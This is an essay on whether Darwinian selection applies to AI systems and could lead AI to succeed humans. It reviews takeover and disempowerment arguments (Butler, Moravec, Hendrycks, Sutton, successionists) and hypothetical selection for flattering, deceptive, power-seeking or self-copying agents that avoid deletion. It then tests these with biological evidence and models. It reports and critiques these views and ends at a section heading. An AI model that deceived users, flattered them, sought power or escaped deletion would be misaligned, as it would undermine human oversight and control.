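# Does natural selection apply to AI systems that could succeed humans?

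## The argument to be judged

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because heritable differences among its members affect how many descendants or copies they leave. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain living things. Within five years a writer had applied it to machines, and some people have believed ever since that machines will one day take over from humans, much as one species takes over from another. Some AI researchers now warn of this takeover, while others look forward to it. Both groups rely on an argument that begins with ordinary biology.

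### How natural selection works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives one of Darwin's own examples near its start. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The long-legged ones run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more pups. If the pups take after their parents, each generation contains more long-legged wolves than the last, and in time the trait is common. Darwin took the word "selection" from animal breeders, who choose which animals reproduce, and used it for a process in which hunger and cold have the same effect without anyone choosing.

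The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions. Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes the 1985 version in his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, and in slightly plainer words it runs:

- **Variation.** Members of the population differ in their traits.
- **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- **Differences in fitness.** Different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either at once or in later generations.

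Lewontin held that each condition is necessary and that the three together are enough. If every wolf had the same legs, no type of leg could spread. If pups' legs had no connection with their parents' legs, the good hunters could not pass on their advantage. But all three conditions can hold without the population changing. Godfrey-Smith describes a population of two large and two small individuals in which the large ones leave more offspring, but a large parent sometimes has a small child. If the large pair leaves three offspring, one of them small, and the small pair leaves one small offspring, the next generation again has two of each. The large pair's advantage in reproduction was cancelled by imperfect inheritance.

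Fitness is the expected number of descendants or copies that a variant leaves in a given environment. "Expected" has its statistical meaning, so an organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten has a fitness of five. Actual numbers differ from expected ones through luck, and biologists call change that comes from luck drift. The distinction between expected and actual numbers keeps the theory from being circular. If "fitter" only meant "left more offspring", then "the fittest survive" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. That is an old complaint against Darwin's theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* starts from it. An argument about AI is circular in the same way if it simply calls whichever model has spread furthest the fittest. To predict anything, it has to name in advance the traits that raise the expected number of copies.

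A claim that selection favours a certain kind of AI is incomplete unless it also names the environment. Philosophers of biology write the comparison as "x is fitter than y in E", where E is an environment. Thick fur helps an animal in an arctic winter but harms it in a desert, so if the climate warms, a furry animal's fitness falls even though the animal hasn't changed. An AI system's environment consists largely of people and institutions, including those who buy it, pay for its computing and decide what the law permits. A chatbot that flatters its users may spread where developers copy whatever users rate highly, but disappear where buyers test for flattery.

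Lewontin's conditions do not include DNA, cells or living matter, so philosophers call natural selection substrate-neutral, meaning it can run on any material that supplies variation, heredity and differences in fitness. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that Darwin thought selection applied to languages, that later researchers built a field of cultural evolution on the same idea, and that programmers use genetic algorithms, which breed candidate solutions to a problem. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors state that the conditions also apply to AIs.

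Substrate neutrality removes the objection that natural selection cannot act on programs because they run on silicon, but it leaves open whether any particular population of programs varies and inherits in the required way. Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and populations can meet them to different degrees. Most computer viruses multiply, some faster than others, but Boudry and Friederich class them as only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because the copying introduces no new variants.

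### Butler and Moravec

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote it under the name "Cellarius", four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the great steamships of his day, and suggested that watches might drive clocks to extinction as later animals had replaced the early saurians. He asked what creature would follow man as ruler of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected humans to survive and become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

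Two points in Butler's letter have held up well. He saw that usefulness to humans plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He also saw that machines would need people until they had their own reproductive organs, which he thought was a long way off. The letter is at least half a joke, and its tone shifts. Butler describes the successors as serene beings free of sin and envy, then ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. Arguments for welcoming such successors and warnings against them both start from this newspaper letter.

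The roboticist Hans Moravec removed Butler's reservation about reproduction. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argued that human culture already evolves outside the genes, in books and computers, and depends on biological people only to keep it going. Sooner or later machines would handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would have lost the evolutionary race. Moravec called this a genetic takeover. Although he wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", he wanted people to help steer towards this "postbiological" future.

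Natural selection works through local, short-term advantage, one generation at a time. It has no foresight and does not drive life towards ever greater perfection. Boudry and Friederich point out that many early predictions of a "next stage of evolution", and some recent ones, assumed that it does, and so concluded that intelligent machines had to come next. Without that assumption, anyone who wants to show that machines will succeed humans has to argue for it step by step.

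### What "succession" can mean

Succession here means that control over the future passes from biological humans to artificial agents, whether or not humans die out. Successionism is the view that succession by AI would be good or that people should welcome it. Writers conflate very different outcomes, and an argument for one may not support another.

The most extreme outcome is human extinction, which some successionists accept. The journalist Sigal Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes people who would hand the world to AI "even if that means we go extinct". She met employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the gathering she attended.

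Humans might instead survive but lose control, as in Butler's picture of the horse and the dog. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of this. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a good life for themselves, such as by getting food and shelter or forming friendships. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. These can occur separately. For example, people who are healthy, comfortable and busy, and so not incapacitated, could still have no say in large decisions. Extinction would almost certainly bring disenfranchisement. Bales thinks disenfranchisement would also make extinction more likely, though not certain, because the decisions would no longer lie with beings who care whether humanity continues.

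A third possibility is that humans might change into something else, through implants, altered genes or copying their minds into computers. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), stresses the difference between this and replacement by machines built from scratch, and reports that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement but hope for transformation. Torres opposes both, and expects unmodified humans to die out either way. When one kind of agent displaces another, the change is in which kind leaves copies. But a person who uploads their mind changes within a single life, and an entire population could do the same without anyone out-reproducing anyone else. An argument from selection therefore applies to this third outcome only if altered humans multiply faster than unaltered ones.

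### Six steps

No single author gives the argument in exactly this form, but most versions, friendly and hostile, draw on these steps:

1. When an environment changes, traits that are advantageous in the new environment spread.
2. Populations of AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so selection acts on them.
3. Whatever selects among AI systems favours traits that work against humans, such as deception or the pursuit of power.
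4. Digital systems gain an edge over humans from lower upkeep. Upkeep means the resources an agent needs to keep running, whether food and sleep or electricity, chips, cooling and repair.
5. That edge leads to the replacement of humans by AI systems.
6. The replacement is acceptable, or good.

The best-known warning comes from Hendrycks (2023), who argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between militaries will spread selfish AI agents until humans lose control. The best-known person to welcome succession is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), who told Dwarkesh Patel (2025) that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable and that people should feel proud of it. Both expect AI to surpass human intelligence and power to move towards the more capable agents, and both doubt that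 humanity will coordinate well enough by default to hold AI back. They disagree about step 6, where Hendrycks considers the outcome a catastrophe and proposes ways to prevent it, while Sutton thinks humans can choose to see the machines as their offspring.

Those who warn about succession and those who welcome it mostly agree on steps 1 to 5. The warnings rest mainly on step 3, which those who welcome succession tend to pass over or reverse, as Butler did when he gave his machines a better character than their makers. Sutton also relies on more than selection. He describes the coming change as a move from replicators, things that copy themselves, to things that minds design. He reaches step 5 by a different argument, from the premise that the most intelligent agents gain resources and power over time.

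Some contributions to the debate consist almost entirely of step 6. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres collects the alarmed reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Whatever Musk intended, his remark is a judgement about what would count as success, and facts about evolution cannot establish it.

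Any one step could be false even if the others are true, and writers reject different ones. Boudry and Friederich accept step 2 in its minimal sense but reject step 3. They argue that breeders have made dogs tamer than wolves, and that developers who choose which AI systems to copy could favour docility in the same way. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), whose title quotes a view he once held, the writer David Shapiro agrees that machines will overtake humans in practically every useful ability. He stops before step 5 because he thinks people want to go on existing and nobody will fund their own replacement. He considers the reply that replacement might happen gradually without anyone intending it, but is not convinced. Bales questions the same move for a different reason. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems acquire great power, and still finds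 that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require an extremely strong version of that assumption. Hendrycks accepts the danger in the first five steps but rejects the sixth.

Each uncertain step lowers the probability that the whole argument holds. Suppose a reader gives each of the first five steps a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it is about 59 per cent. Step 6 does not belong in this calculation because it is a claim about value, which a reader could reject even if certain of the first five steps.

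If a step in the argument fails, natural selection is not the reason to expect succession, and that affects what people should do about it. AI systems could still succeed humans in other ways. They might seek power without having evolved to do so, because power helps with almost any goal, an idea that AI researchers call instrumental convergence. People might also hand over control on purpose. The following sections test the steps in order, beginning with the conditions under which an advantageous trait spreads and how long that takes.

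## Working out whether and how fast an advantageous trait spreads

Step 1 of the argument is that when an environment changes, traits that help in the new environment spread. Biologists have observed this many times, and in a few cases they have measured how large the advantage was and how long the trait took to spread. They have also found useful traits that lost their advantage when conditions changed again, and others that never spread.

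### The peppered moth

Peppered moths fly at night and rest on trees by day, when birds hunt for them. British peppered moths were once almost all pale with black speckles, a pattern that hid them on lichen-covered bark. The first reported sighting of a black one was in Manchester in 1848. Coal smoke was killing the lichen and covering the bark with soot, and by 1895 about 98 per cent of Manchester's peppered moths were black. The colour came from a single mutation, a piece of mobile DNA inserted in the gene *cortex*. Van't Hof, Campagne and colleagues used the surrounding DNA to estimate, in *The industrial melanism mutation in British peppered moths is a transposable element*, that the insertion most likely happened in 1819, with a wide margin of error.

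Parliament passed Clean Air Acts from the 1950s, and the lichen grew back as the smoke cleared. In the industrial heartland, the black form has fallen from about 99 per cent of moths to under 5 per cent since 1970. Van't Hof and colleagues estimate that the mutation took about 200 generations, at one generation a year, to spread from one moth to almost every moth in some regions and then decline almost to extinction.

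In 1955 the Oxford zoologist Bernard Kettlewell released marked moths of both colours in a sooty wood near Birmingham and a clean one in Dorset, then trapped survivors. In Birmingham he recaptured 52 per cent of the black moths and 25 per cent of the pale ones. In Dorset he recaptured 6 per cent of the black and 12.5 per cent of the pale. Each colour was recaptured at about twice the rate of the other in the wood that suited it. Critics objected that he had put the moths on tree trunks, where they might not normally rest, and had released so many that birds may have learned to look for them.

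The geneticist Michael Majerus designed a larger experiment to meet these objections but died before publishing the results, which Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). Over six years Majerus released 4,864 moths in a Cambridgeshire garden, at most a dozen a night. He let each one settle inside a netting sleeve around a branch, took the sleeve away before dawn and looked for the moth four hours after sunrise. If it had gone, he counted it as eaten, because peppered moths rarely fly by day. Of the 4,522 pale moths, 963 (21 per cent) disappeared, as did 100 of the 342 black moths (29 per cent). Majerus saw birds of nine species take about a quarter of the missing moths. He also found 135 wild moths at rest, 35 per cent of them on trunks, so Kettlewell's choice of trunks had been less artificial than his critics thought.

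After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a black moth's chance of surviving a day was about 9 per cent lower than a pale moth's. The sample of black moths was small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 16 per cent. But moths live for several days, so even a modest daily difference adds up, and lower survival among black moths fits the decline of the black form.

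Black wings were adaptive for moths in Manchester in 1895 but harmful a century later, after a law on smoke reversed the advantage. An observer in 1895 who projected the trend forward would have predicted that pale moths would die out. People making forecasts about AI could make the same mistake if they assume that a trait that is advantageous today will remain so.

### From an advantage to a date

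The selection coefficient, written s, is the proportional fitness advantage of one variant over another in each generation. If ordinary members of a population leave one copy each on average and favoured members leave 1.1, then s is 0.1.

Let p be the favoured variant's share of the population. In the next generation its members contribute p(1 + s) copies and the others contribute 1 − p, which makes 1 + sp in total. The new share is therefore

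p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

With s = 0.1, a variant at 1 per cent rises to about 1.1 per cent after one generation, while a variant at 50 per cent rises to 52.4 per cent. The share grows unevenly, but the odds, meaning the favoured share divided by the other share, grow by a factor of exactly 1 + s each generation.

This gives a quick way to work out times. A share of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99, and a share of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1. To get from one to the other, the odds have to grow 9,801-fold. The number of generations is the logarithm of 9,801 divided by the logarithm of 1 + s, which comes to about 96 when s is 0.1 and about 924 when s is 0.01. How long that takes in years depends on the length of a generation:

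| One generation | Time from 1% to 99% at s = 0.1 | Time from 1% to 99% at s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (humans) | 2,400 years | 23,100 years |
| 4 months (a model release cycle) | 32 years | 308 years |
| 1 day (a copying cycle) | about 3 months | about 2½ years |

As the middle row shows, a 10 per cent advantage takes 32 years to spread if developers produce a new generation only when they release a new model. Faster change requires either faster copying or a much bigger advantage. A variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rival (s = 1) needs only 13 or 14 generations, or about four and a half years if a new model is released every four months. Anyone who predicts a quick takeover by selection should therefore be able to give the length of a generation and a rough value for s. The table also assumes that s stays constant, which it did not for the moths.

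The formula can also be run backwards to estimate s from two observed shares. On the Wirral, near Liverpool, the black moth fell from about 90 per cent in 1970 to under 20 per cent in 1995. The odds in favour of the pale form rose at least 36-fold in 25 generations, or about 15 per cent a generation. That agrees with the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Cook and colleagues give for selection against the black form, even though the formula leaves out the details of moth genetics. Estimates from short records are less reliable. Near Majerus's garden the black form fell from 12 per cent to 1 per cent between 2001 and 2007, and the same calculation gives an s of about 0.5. When only one moth in a hundred is black, trapping a few more or fewer black moths changes the estimate a great deal.

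One variant's share of a population can rise without the other variant dying out. Suppose a population starts with 990 ordinary individuals that exactly replace themselves and 10 favoured ones that grow by 10 per cent a generation. After 96 generations there are about 94,000 favoured individuals, making up 99 per cent of the population, but there are still 990 ordinary ones. The ordinary kind shrinks only if something such as food or space limits the total, so that the favoured kind grows at its expense. An argument that AI systems will come to outnumber humans therefore does not by itself show that they will replace humans.

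### When an advantageous trait fails to spread

The table starts from a variant that already makes up 1 per cent of the population. Many useful traits never become that common, and some never appear. Black moths could not have spread before the mutation that made them black arose, however much soot was on the trees. Waste from metal mines poisons most plants. Bell (2017), in *Evolutionary Rescue*, reports that the species that survive on it already had some heritable resistance, while populations with little or none usually fail to evolve resistance. Selection can reverse a change only while some of the old variety remains. The pale moth could return to the industrial cities because it had never completely disappeared.

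A new variant that begins as a single copy can vanish by chance (drift), however useful it is. When its advantage is small, it has about a 37 per cent chance of leaving no copies in the first generation, according to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*.

The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out how to calculate the chance of long-term survival, in work that *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* describes. While a variant is rare, its carriers hardly affect one another, so each one's line of descent survives or dies out independently. Let P be the chance that a line starting from one copy survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do. If the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + s (in what statisticians call a Poisson distribution), then

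1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

For small s, the solution is close to P = 2s. A new variant with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting in a large population. It would have to arise about 35 times to have an even chance of becoming established at least once. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations that followed a single new variant in a population of 250,000 until it disappeared or took over, repeated 200,000 times for each value of s. The results were close to 2s for small advantages and below it for larger ones. At s = 0.1, the equation gives about 18 per cent, while 2s gives 20 per cent.

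An advantageous variant is less likely to spread when some individuals leave far more offspring than others. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove a more general rule that the chance is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. The variance is 1 in the simplest case. If it were 10, because a few lucky individuals left most of the offspring, a new variant with a 10 per cent advantage would have only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading. An AI developer can avoid most of the risk of losing a better version by chance if it gives that version to a million users on the same day. Drift matters more for a variant that arises by accident in one copy.

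Some traits help in one way and do harm in another. *Regulatory and evolutionary adaptation of yeast to acute lethal ethanol stress* cites an experiment in which yeast that doubled 0.34 times an hour had a 1 per cent survival rate under severe stress, while yeast that doubled 0.26 times an hour had a 30 per cent survival rate. Which type spreads depends on how often the stress comes. If both keep growing at these rates, the fast type needs about 61 hours to make up for its heavier losses, so it spreads only if the shocks are further apart than that. The trade-off may not be absolute, since the same paper describes an evolved strain that survived stress well and grew about as fast as ordinary yeast, although the experiments could not rule out that a few slow-growing cells accounted for some of the survival.

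Finally, the environment can change too fast. The coefficient s measures relative fitness, which is how well one variant does compared with another, but a population also needs enough absolute fitness to replace itself. If even its best variant leaves fewer than one surviving offspring per individual, that variant will take a growing share of a shrinking population until none are left. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a variant that can sustain itself spreads in time to prevent extinction. The population falls and then recovers, so a graph of its size over time is U-shaped.

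Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested the idea in 2009 by exposing hundreds of yeast populations to salt at concentrations that normally kill yeast. Some populations recovered, in as few as 25 generations. Populations below a certain size died out. To survive, a population had to be large enough to contain some resistant cells at the start and to avoid dying out by chance while those cells multiplied.

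The speed of the change also matters. Bell describes a later experiment in which researchers gave bacteria an antibiotic either in one sudden dose or in slowly rising amounts. Very few of the populations given the sudden dose survived, but most of the others did. The gradual increase gave them time to acquire one mutation that protected against a low dose and then another against a higher one. Results this clear come mainly from laboratories. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* points out that researchers in the wild seldom have enough populations to compare, and cannot easily tell whether a species recovered because it evolved or because conditions improved.

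In one model that Bell cites, a population can keep up with a changing environment indefinitely only if the best value of a trait moves by no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. Humans have about four generations in a century, so their limit would be less than half a standard deviation per century. If AI changes the conditions of human life within a few decades, genetic evolution will do almost nothing to help people adapt, and they will have to rely on learning, technology and law.

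### Separating selection from editing

The spread formula assumes that every copy is like its parent. Developers, however, alter their systems between one version and the next. An equation by George Price, who took up evolutionary theory after careers in chemistry and journalism, covers both kinds of change:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of some trait in each parent, w is the parent's fitness (the number of copies it leaves), and Δz is the difference in the trait between the parent and its copies. A bar or an E marks an average. The change in the average trait, multiplied by average fitness, is the sum of two terms. The covariance is the part due to selection, and it is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term is transmission change, which covers any difference that arises in copying, including deliberate editing, with each parent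 weighted by the number of copies it leaves.

The proof begins with the average trait among the copies. Multiplied by w̄, it equals the average of w(z + Δz), which is the average of wz plus the average of wΔz. Subtracting w̄z̄ from both sides leaves w̄ times the change in the average trait on the left. On the right, the average of wz minus w̄z̄ is by definition the covariance of w and z, and the average of wΔz remains.

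Price's equation follows from definitions alone, so it is always true but predicts nothing by itself. Forecasting several generations ahead requires knowing how the covariance between the trait and fitness will change as the population changes. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, recommends the equation as a definition of selection that applies to anything, living or not.

Suppose two variants of an AI assistant are equally common. One flatters users in 20 per cent of its answers and the other in 60 per cent, so the average is 40 per cent. Developers copy the first at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of 1.5. These figures are illustrative, but a preference of this kind is realistic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6 per cent of 500 people who tried three chatbots chose to continue with the flattering one.

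Average fitness (w̄) is 1.25 and average flattery (z̄) is 40 per cent. The average of wz is (1 × 20 + 1.5 × 60) / 2 = 55, and w̄z̄ is 1.25 × 40 = 50, so the covariance of fitness and flattery is 5. Dividing this by w̄ gives 4 percentage points, so selection alone raises average flattery from 40 to 44 per cent.

Now suppose the developers also cut flattery by 10 points in every copy they make. The transmission term is 1.25 × (−10) = −12.5, and dividing by 1.25 gives a fall of 10 points. The total change is 4 − 10 = −6, so average flattery drops to 34 per cent. Selection still favours the more flattering variant, whose share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, but that variant now flatters in only 50 per cent of its answers. In this example, editing outweighs selection whenever it cuts flattery by more than 4 points.

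Editing could just as easily increase flattery. If each round of training added 10 points, the average would rise to 54 per cent in one generation. Selection alone could never raise it above 60 per cent, because it can only make existing variants more or less common. Since designers can change what is passed on, a forecast based on selection alone may get the size or even the direction of the change wrong. We cannot infer from this ability whether designers will make AI systems safer.

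In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) found the same thing in a simulation of songs. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 singers learned from five singers in the previous generation. In one version, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, so selection favoured complexity. But they forgot some of the harder passages and replaced them with simpler ones, and the songs became simpler over time. In a second version, learners preferred simple songs and copied them accurately. In a third, they chose teachers at random but still simplified what they heard. Complexity fell along almost the same curve in all three versions.

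Biologists can often infer selection from a steady trend because DNA is copied very accurately and the errors have little consistent direction, which usually keeps the transmission term close to zero. This inference is unreliable for AI systems. If flattery rises by 4 points from one generation of assistants to the next, developers might have copied the flattering variant more often, or they might have trained every new version to flatter a little more. To distinguish these causes, an investigator would need to know how many copies each version left and how each new version differed from its predecessor.

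## Checking whether a population of AI systems can evolve by selection

Step 2 of the argument is that members of a population of AI systems vary, inherit traits and differ in fitness, so selection acts on the population. Checking this requires first deciding what counts as a member. It could be a file of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), one running copy of that file, a written prompt, or even a company that uses the model. Step 2 holds for only some of these.

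### What counts as a parent and a copy

Counting descendants requires knowing which things are parents and which are offspring. Botanists have argued for decades about how to make this distinction. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives the example of quaking aspens, where hundreds of apparently separate trees grow from one root system. They could be hundreds of individuals or one individual that has grown. The biologist Daniel Janzen proposed treating all the dandelions that descend asexually from a single seed as one scattered plant.

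Which AI model is fitter also depends on what counts as an individual. Suppose model A runs as two million copies, but developers build only one later model from it. Model B runs as ten thousand copies, and developers build thirty later models from it. A is fitter if the individuals are running copies, but B is fitter if they are trained models. Either choice is reasonable, but it has to stay the same throughout an argument.

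Godfrey-Smith defines reproduction broadly, asking only that we know "who came from who, and roughly where one begins and another ends". Offspring need not be genetically new, because bacteria divide into nearly identical cells and clearly evolve. A parent need not supply any material either. A retrovirus such as HIV makes an infected cell build new virus particles, which need not contain any part of the old one. AI systems can therefore reproduce in the relevant sense even though they depend on engineers and data centres to copy them.

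The individuals must also belong to the same population. According to *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, this means they affect one another's fitness. Two chatbots that compete for the same customers do this. A chatbot and a program that reads X-rays mostly don't, so growth in the number of chatbots isn't evidence of selection against X-ray programs.

Some researchers doubt that selection needs parents. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated two types of unit that never reproduce. The surroundings produce both types at random, and each unit changes them in a way that makes its own type more likely to appear. Every so often all the units die, but the changes they made remain. The type that was better at changing its surroundings could still become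 more common. The simulation concerns the origin of life, but something similar could happen if text written by one AI model ended up in the training data of unrelated models. However, the standard account of selection requires parents, and most arguments about AI rely on that account.

### Five candidates

The table applies Lewontin's conditions to five kinds of thing that people might have in mind when they say that AI evolves.

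| Candidate | Parent and copy | Variation | Heredity | Differences in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory's successive models | A model and its successor | Little, because few exist at once | Partial, through shared data, code and sometimes weights | Hard to measure with so few successors |
| Open-weight models and their fine-tuned descendants | A published model and versions trained from it | Plenty | Strong, because training starts from the parent's weights | Large |
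| Prompts and agent templates | A text and an edited copy | Plenty | Strong, apart from the edits | Yes, if people copy the ones that work |
| Agents that copy themselves | A running agent and the copy it starts | None if copies are exact and stay so | Strong | Yes, if some copies get more computing power or avoid deletion |
| Firms that use AI | Often no clear parent | Plenty | Moderate, as firms keep their habits and imitate others | Mostly differences in growth and survival |

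Boudry and Friederich accept that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 form a line of descent. But selection needs a population of variants that exist at the same time. If a laboratory retires each model when the next one arrives, those models do not form one. Selection could still take place inside the laboratory, where researchers try out many versions and develop a few, or between the models of competing laboratories. These are different populations, so each needs to be checked separately.

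Open-weight models are the clearest case. Their developers publish the weights, and other people download and fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 descendants of one IBM language model over five generations. The model had 18 direct offspring, only two of which had offspring of their own.

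Prompts and agent templates (the standing instructions and tools that turn a model into an agent) also meet all three conditions well. Anyone can copy or edit one in minutes, so a generation can be very short.

An agent that makes perfect copies of itself, like most computer viruses, meets the heredity condition but produces no new variants. Copies would begin to differ if each kept its own memory or rewrote its own instructions, and passed the changes on to its own copies.

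Firms fit less well, because a successful firm usually grows instead of producing new firms. Boudry and Friederich treat growth without distinct acts of reproduction, as in empires, as a marginal case. They think products fit better, since new products descend from old ones and customers decide which lines continue. Nelson discusses a looser position in *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*: business practices and species both change through variation and selection, but the details may be very different.

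### Paradigm and marginal populations

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. In a paradigm case, selection can build complicated adaptations by accumulating many small improvements. A marginal case may meet the minimal conditions but lacks some of the features that make this possible. The difference is a matter of degree, and he compares populations on several scales.

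One scale is copying fidelity, because evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Godfrey-Smith estimates that a dividing human cell makes about two single-letter errors when copying roughly six billion letters of DNA. Copying a file of model weights normally introduces no errors, but fine-tuning can change billions of weights at once. AI systems therefore tend to be either exact copies or extensively altered ones.

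The clearest examples of populations that evolve by selection also change in small steps. A fine-tuned model may be similar to the model it came from, but a laboratory can replace one design with another in a single generation.

Smoothness is a property of what biologists call a fitness landscape, in which each point is a possible design and its height is that design's fitness. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* describes a population that moves one mutation at a time to a neighbouring point if that point is higher. The population can climb a long way on a smooth landscape, but on a rugged one it gets stuck on a low peak, where every single step leads down. AI systems are smooth in some ways and rugged in others. A slight change to a model's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly, but one wrong character can stop an agent's code from running. Engineers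 can get off a low peak by changing several parts together or by adding a module that someone else has made.

In paradigm cases of evolution by selection, each individual inherits from a small number of parents. An AI system may have a parent model, but its developers also take methods from published papers, code from shared libraries and data from many places. Some developers merge the weights of several models into one.

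Another of Godfrey-Smith's scales measures how much an individual's success depends on its own traits. A model may be installed on millions of phones because of a contract between two companies. We would then learn little from its spread about which traits of models are advantageous.

On most of these scales, fine-tuned open models are closer to the paradigm than a large laboratory's successive flagship models are.

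### Designed leaps and borrowed ideas

Large designed changes weaken the case that AI systems evolve by natural selection, because selection then has less influence on how the systems turn out. When changes are small, a child's fitness is close to its parent's, and each generation builds on variants that have already succeeded. When engineers design a system afresh, its success depends more on what they understood than on which earlier variants left the most copies. Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to aircraft, which improved partly through trial and error and partly because engineers knew some aerodynamics. They think the same would hold if an AI system were the designer.

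Borrowing weakens the case in another way. Suppose ten laboratories each have one model, and one laboratory discovers and publishes a better training method. Within a year the other nine have adopted it. The share of models trained with the method has risen from 10 to 100 per cent, but each laboratory still has one model and no line has died out. In the Price equation, the whole increase is transmission change. Anyone who saw only the rising share might conclude that the inventor's models had displaced the rest.

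Borrowing does not rule out evolution, since living things do it too. Bacteria often pass genes to cells that are not their offspring, and biologists have found the same in some plants and animals. But borrowing mixes the lines of descent, so a trait can spread even if the line that first had it does not.

We can describe the spread of the training method as selection if we count the method itself as the individual. It then had one copy at the start and ten at the end, and it competed with other training methods. This is legitimate, but it supports conclusions only about methods. It cannot show that one family of models will displace another, let alone that AI systems will displace people.

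Defenders of step 2 can reply that Lewontin's conditions do not require variation to be blind or random. If developers design ten versions of an assistant and users keep only two, selection has taken place. Boudry and Friederich rightly concede this. Step 2 is true of several AI populations in the minimal sense that they meet Lewontin's conditions. But meeting these conditions implies only that variants which leave more copies become more common, not that selection will build complicated traits over many generations or that those traits will resemble the ones it built in animals.

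Researchers who study human culture have had the same dispute. Nettle points out that "Darwinian" can always be defined broadly enough to include cultural change, so the useful question is whether the label helps to explain anything. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of model, each a special case of the one before. Evolutionary models track changes in how common different types are, selectional models explain those changes by selection, and replicative models add that the items are copied. The paper warns that selectional models of culture have left out how much people reconstruct what they pass on. AI could evolve in the broadest of these senses without selection or copying, so claims about either need separate evidence.

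### The family trees of open models

The best evidence on heredity among AI models comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Laufer and colleagues collected records of 1.86 million models and used the developers' labels to link each fine-tuned model to its parent. Some lines of descent were nearly 40 generations long.

The researchers measured how alike two models were by comparing their metadata and their model cards. The metadata is a set of tags giving details such as the model's licence, task and languages, and the model card is a document that describes the model and its uses. The main measure counts the words and two-word phrases in the metadata, gives more weight to rare ones, and scores the similarity of two models between 0 and 1. The researchers repeated the analysis with simpler word counts and with the number of characters that would have to change to turn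 one text into the other. They also ran all three measures on the model cards. The general pattern was the same each time.

Related models were much more alike than pairs chosen at random, as expected if models inherit traits from their parents. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite. Suppose each child keeps 90 per cent of its parent's tags and changes the other 10 per cent at random. It then matches its parent on 90 per cent of tags, but two siblings match on only about 81 per cent, because a tag has to survive in both. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they are changing in the same direction.

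Individual traits changed quickly and in a consistent order. About 15 per cent of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, and 23 per cent had a different task. Licences tended to move from restrictive to permissive, sometimes apparently against the terms of the original. Models that listed many languages had descendants that listed only English. Model cards shrank to about half the length of the parent model's card.

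Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market and developers' habits. They may be right, but the trends are transmission changes and do not show that models with a certain trait leave more descendants.

Labelling may also explain part of the similarity between siblings. About 30 per cent of derivative models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", so the same software may have described many siblings in the same words. *Culture without copying or selection* reports simulations of a related effect, in which items become alike because each act of transmission pushes them towards the same form. The Hugging Face study did not compare the models' weights or behaviour, and two models with identical tags could behave quite differently. It also left merged models out of the similarity analysis because they have more than one parent. The study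 establishes that related open models tend to have similar descriptions, and that people change those descriptions in predictable directions.

### When systems pass on what they learn

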